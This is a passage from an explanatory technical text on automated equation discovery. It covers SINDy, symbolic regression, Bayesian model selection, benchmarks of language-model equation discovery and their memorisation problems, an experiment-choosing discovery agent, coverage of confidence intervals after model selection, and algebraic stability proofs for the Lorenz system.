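Even clean data can support the wrong equations if they cover too few conditions. Brunton and colleagues simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and forming a trail of swirls behind it. They summarised the 292,500 numbers in the simulation by three coordinates: $x$ and $y$ describe the swirls and $z$ the change in the average flow. Once the flow has settled, $z$ is nearly equal to $x^2+y^2$ in suitable units, so the terms $xz$ and $x^3+xy^2$ have nearly the same value. When the data included the period before the flow settled, SINDy correctly selected quadratic terms such as $xz$. Without that period, it selected cubic terms and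 failed to find how $z$ changes.

The early weeks of an epidemic create the same difficulty. While $s$ is close to 1, the terms $si$ and $i$ are almost equal, so the shortest equation that fits is $i' = i$, which has no term that would slow the epidemic down.

### Evolving and scoring whole expressions

SINDy adds up terms from a fixed list, so it can't find a law with an unknown constant in a denominator, such as $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$ for O'Hagan's simple machine. Symbolic regression searches over whole expressions instead. The evolutionary version starts with a population of random formulas, each stored as a tree of operations. It changes some at random, swaps branches between others, and keeps those that fit best. PySR, a widely used program, also simplifies the expressions and adjusts their constants numerically. Such searches usually return the most accurate formula they find at each length,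 and the user has to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra term.

Bayesian scoring makes that decision by a rule. It gives each structure a probability based on how well it predicts the data, averaged over the plausible values of its constants. A common approximation is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC} = -2\,\ell(\hat\theta) + p\log N,$$

where $\ell(\hat\theta)$ is the log-likelihood at the best fit, $p$ the number of constants and $N$ the number of measurements. The structure with the lowest score wins. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) applies Bayesian methods to SINDy, with priors that favour coefficients of zero.

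With limited data, even a sensible rule such as BIC can choose the wrong structure. Suppose an engineer uses BIC to choose between the simple machine's true law and a straight line, given 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. The true law has one more constant, so BIC selects it only if it increases $2\ell$ by more than $\log 91 \approx 4.5$. With the noise in O'Hagan's example, the increase is too small in about six data sets out of ten, and BIC selects the straight line.

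### How often programs find the law

Since about 2024, researchers have used language models to propose equations, but the models may be recalling known laws rather than discovering them. Many test problems come from physics textbooks. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-SRBench* that the error on such problems often dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall. Their benchmark tries to prevent recall with 239 less familiar problems. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable, and 128, called LSR-Synth, combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include the ordinary decay term $-kA$ and an unfamiliar term such as $kA^2/(1+bA^4)$.

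The best systems in 2025 found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the LSR-Synth problems. A language model checked whether two formulas had the same form, and its results matched human judgments in 94.6% of a sample of 130.

Numerical accuracy scores have since risen a lot. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) optimised the instructions and workflow of a team of language-model agents. Averaged over three language models, the system predicted held-out data to within 1% on 61.3% of LSR-Synth problems, after discarding the worst 5% of each problem's test points. PySR alone reached 32.8%. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 79.1% without discarding any points.

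Much of the second result comes from the system's numerical tools rather than the language model that ran it. That model solved none of the problems without tools, while a simple program that ran every tool once in a fixed order, with no language model, solved 77.5%. A stronger language model had written many of the tools while working on LSR-Synth itself. On a separate set of physics problems that played no part in this development, the full system scored 63.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method, so the tools do seem to work more widely. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) also finds that a fixed library, with no information about what the variables mean, can solve a large fraction of the benchmark.

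A close fit doesn't show that the program found the right equation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it compared on LLM-SRBench each found the right form in fewer than 10% of cases. It used a different language model as judge, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. Formulas that fit can still extrapolate. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 85.3% of their formulas were accurate to within 1% on shifted input ranges, but they attribute the increase over the original ranges partly to the new ranges having fewer values near zero, where relative errors are large.

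The best evidence that language models recall known equations comes from a test described in *LLM-ACES* (2026). A model exactly recovered 17 of 63 well-known systems of equations, but only two when the researchers replaced the names of systems and variables with generic labels. *A-SR* (2026) warns that even LLM-SRBench doesn't remove the risk of memorisation, because rearranged equations can keep recognisable parts.

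If a program recalls a known equation rather than finding it in the data, the result is invalid as a benchmark of discovery, but the equation can still support a safety guarantee. Given columns labelled "susceptible" and "infectious", a program should propose the SIR equations, as an epidemiologist would. The evidence for the equations then comes mostly from the scientific literature, and the new data only test them. Recall doesn't help with an effect that nobody has described, such as that of particular clinics closing in one town.

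### The Model Discovery Agent

Most of these programs work with data that someone has already collected. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that also chooses its own experiments. A language model proposes structures, and numerical methods fit their constants and give each structure $m$ a weight $w_m$ by Bayesian scoring. The system then looks for the experiment $a$ on which the weighted models disagree most. For a single measured quantity, it maximises

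$$V(a) = \sum_m w_m\left(\mu_m(a)-\bar\mu(a)\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_m(a)$ is the outcome that structure $m$ predicts and $\bar\mu(a)$ is the weighted average. After each experiment it updates the weights, and if the best model still fits badly, it asks the language model for new structures.

The simple machine shows why this helps. At an effort of 1.5, the straight line predicts an output of 0.85 and the true curve predicts 0.91, a gap much smaller than the measurement error of about 0.25. At an effort of 20, they predict 11.3 and 6.5, so a single measurement would distinguish them. But the most informative experiment may also be the most dangerous, so an engineer would have to exclude unsafe experiments from the search.

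Murphy tested the system in three simulated domains:

| Domain | What the system has to model | Experiments (given + chosen) | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 57 laws for the speed of an enzyme reaction, with seven inputs | 3 + 22 | A language-model agent that uses PySR; a language model predicting outcomes directly |
| GlucoseBench | Glucose and insulin in 30 virtual patients with diabetes | 2 + 4 | Linear autoregression; SINDy; a language model predicting directly |
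| NeuronBench | Six neurons whose ion channels open and close at random | 2 + 8 | A language model predicting directly |

On ChemBench, a law passed if its error on new conditions, measured on a logarithmic scale, was below 0.05. Murphy's system found a passing law in 74.9% of runs after 20 experiments and 78.4% after 25, while the agent using PySR did so in 15.8% at both points. On a subset of 12 reactions, choosing the experiments instead of running random ones cut the squared error after 15 experiments to about a third.

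The comparison favours Murphy's system because nine of the 57 answers were standard rate laws that the system started with. The language model's proposals still mattered, since the system's pass rate after 15 experiments fell by 33 percentage points when Murphy restricted it to those nine laws.

The system could also pass without finding the true law. For one reaction, it passed with an error of 0.033 using the correct formula multiplied by three extra factors, which depended on inputs that don't affect the real rate. Murphy deliberately scores predictions rather than mechanisms, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. That is reasonable for forecasting, but a verifier would need to know how the extra factors behave at untested inputs.

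For the virtual patients, the system forecast glucose better than every baseline but only matched autoregression and SINDy on insulin. The simulator has 13 hidden state variables, and Murphy allowed the proposed models at most six, so none of them could be the true model. Yet after six episodes with one patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight. Murphy acknowledges that the weights cover only structures that have been proposed, so 99.81% can't be used in a safety argument as the probability that the equations are right.

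Models that included randomness did best on the neurons. For one neuron, after ten experiments, the error was 0.38 for a model with random ion channels and 7.41 for a deterministic version. A program that considers only deterministic equations, as SINDy normally does, could not represent that randomness.

### Confidence after choosing the equations

The usual confidence region assumes that the equations were fixed before anyone saw the data. If a program chose the equations using the same data, the region doesn't account for the possibility that slightly different data would have led to different equations. It then contains the true values less often than its stated confidence level implies.

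One reason is that the program can include terms that don't belong. In the Lorenz equation for $\dot x$, 54 of the 56 candidate terms are irrelevant. Suppose their estimates are independent and the modeller keeps every term whose 95% interval excludes zero. On average, 2.7 irrelevant terms remain, and none of their intervals contains the true value, zero.

The program can also drop a term that belongs. Suppose the extended epidemic model, in which infections are proportional to $(S/N)^a$, is correct, with $R_0 = 2$ and $a = 1.2$. The modeller has one large, completely recorded outbreak and uses the simpler SIR equations unless the 95% interval for $a$ excludes 1. In a large-sample calculation, the modeller chooses SIR about three times in four. The final "95%" interval for $R_0$ contains the true value in only about 56% of outbreaks, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

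A common remedy is to choose the equations on one data set and compute the region on another. This works well for irrelevant terms, because on fresh data their intervals contain zero 95% of the time. It hardly helps with missing terms. In the epidemic example, computing the interval from a second outbreak raises coverage only from about 56% to 57%, because the SIR equations are just as wrong about the second outbreak as about the first. If the modeller has to split one data set in half to do this, the intervals also become about 1.4 times as wide.

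Another option is an ensemble, in which the program repeats the search on many random samples of the data and counts how often each term appears. A term that appears in only half the searches is suspect. This takes more computing time but no new data. However, the counts have no coverage guarantee, and the searches can all agree on the wrong terms. This could happen if all the data come from the settled flow behind the cylinder, because $xz$ and $x^3+xy^2$ are then nearly equal in every sample.

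The safest remedy is to keep every structure that the data haven't ruled out. In the epidemic, this means treating $a$ as unknown even when $a = 1$ is plausible, which restores 95% coverage but makes the interval for $R_0$ nearly twice as wide. For a longer list of structures, the modeller can apply the universal inference of Wasserman and colleagues to structures and parameters together, using SINDy or a language model to produce the estimate from the first half of the data. Coverage is still at least 95%, however many structures the modeller considers, as long as the true one is among them.

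The burden falls mainly on the verifier, who has to prove the bound for every structure that still fits the data. For just one of the three Lorenz equations, there are 29,316 ways to choose one, two or three terms from a library of 56. Good data would rule out most of them, but probably not those that differ only under untested conditions.

### What a verifier gains from short equations

Short polynomial equations are useful to a verifier because the proof can use algebra instead of enclosing the trajectory step by step. A textbook example shows that the Lorenz system can't grow without limit. Let $V = x^2+y^2+(z-38)^2$, the squared distance of the state from the point $(0,0,38)$. Substituting the equations gives

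$$\tfrac12\dot V = 962.7 - 10x^2 - y^2 - \tfrac83(z-19)^2.$$

The products $xyz$ from the second and third equations cancel, as do all the terms in $xy$. The right-hand side is negative everywhere outside an ellipsoid, and every point of that ellipsoid is less than 39.3 from $(0,0,38)$. So a trajectory that starts within 39.3 of that point always stays within 39.3 of it. This bound holds for all time, whereas an enclosure of the trajectories would soon become too wide to be useful because the system is chaotic.

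Software can search for functions like $V$. It tries to write an expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative, just as the last three terms above are minus a sum of squares. The search takes a lot of computation when the number of variables and the degree are large, so it suits the kind of equations SINDy produces.

The proof can also allow for errors in the coefficients. If each of the seven may be wrong by up to 0.03%, the accuracy that Brunton and colleagues reported, the products no longer cancel exactly. But at a distance of 45 from $(0,0,38)$, $\tfrac12\dot V$ is at most about −484 for the exact equations, and the errors add at most about 60, so it stays negative. Therefore, for every model in this uncertainty set, a trajectory that starts within 45 of that point stays within 45 of it.

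An extra term can do more harm than an inaccurate coefficient. Adding $0.000001\,y^5$ to the equation for $\dot y$ changes it by only 0.1 when $y$ is 10. At $y = 45$, $x = 0$ and $z = 38$, however, the term adds about 8,300 to $\tfrac12\dot V$, which would otherwise be about −2,025, making it positive, so the proof fails. A least-squares fit to noisy data that kept all 56 candidates would usually contain many such small terms, so deleting them makes the proof possible. But an engineer can't tell from noisy data that such a coefficient is exactly zero. To rely on the proof, the engineer needs a physical reason why the term is absent, or a limit on its size within which the proof still holds.
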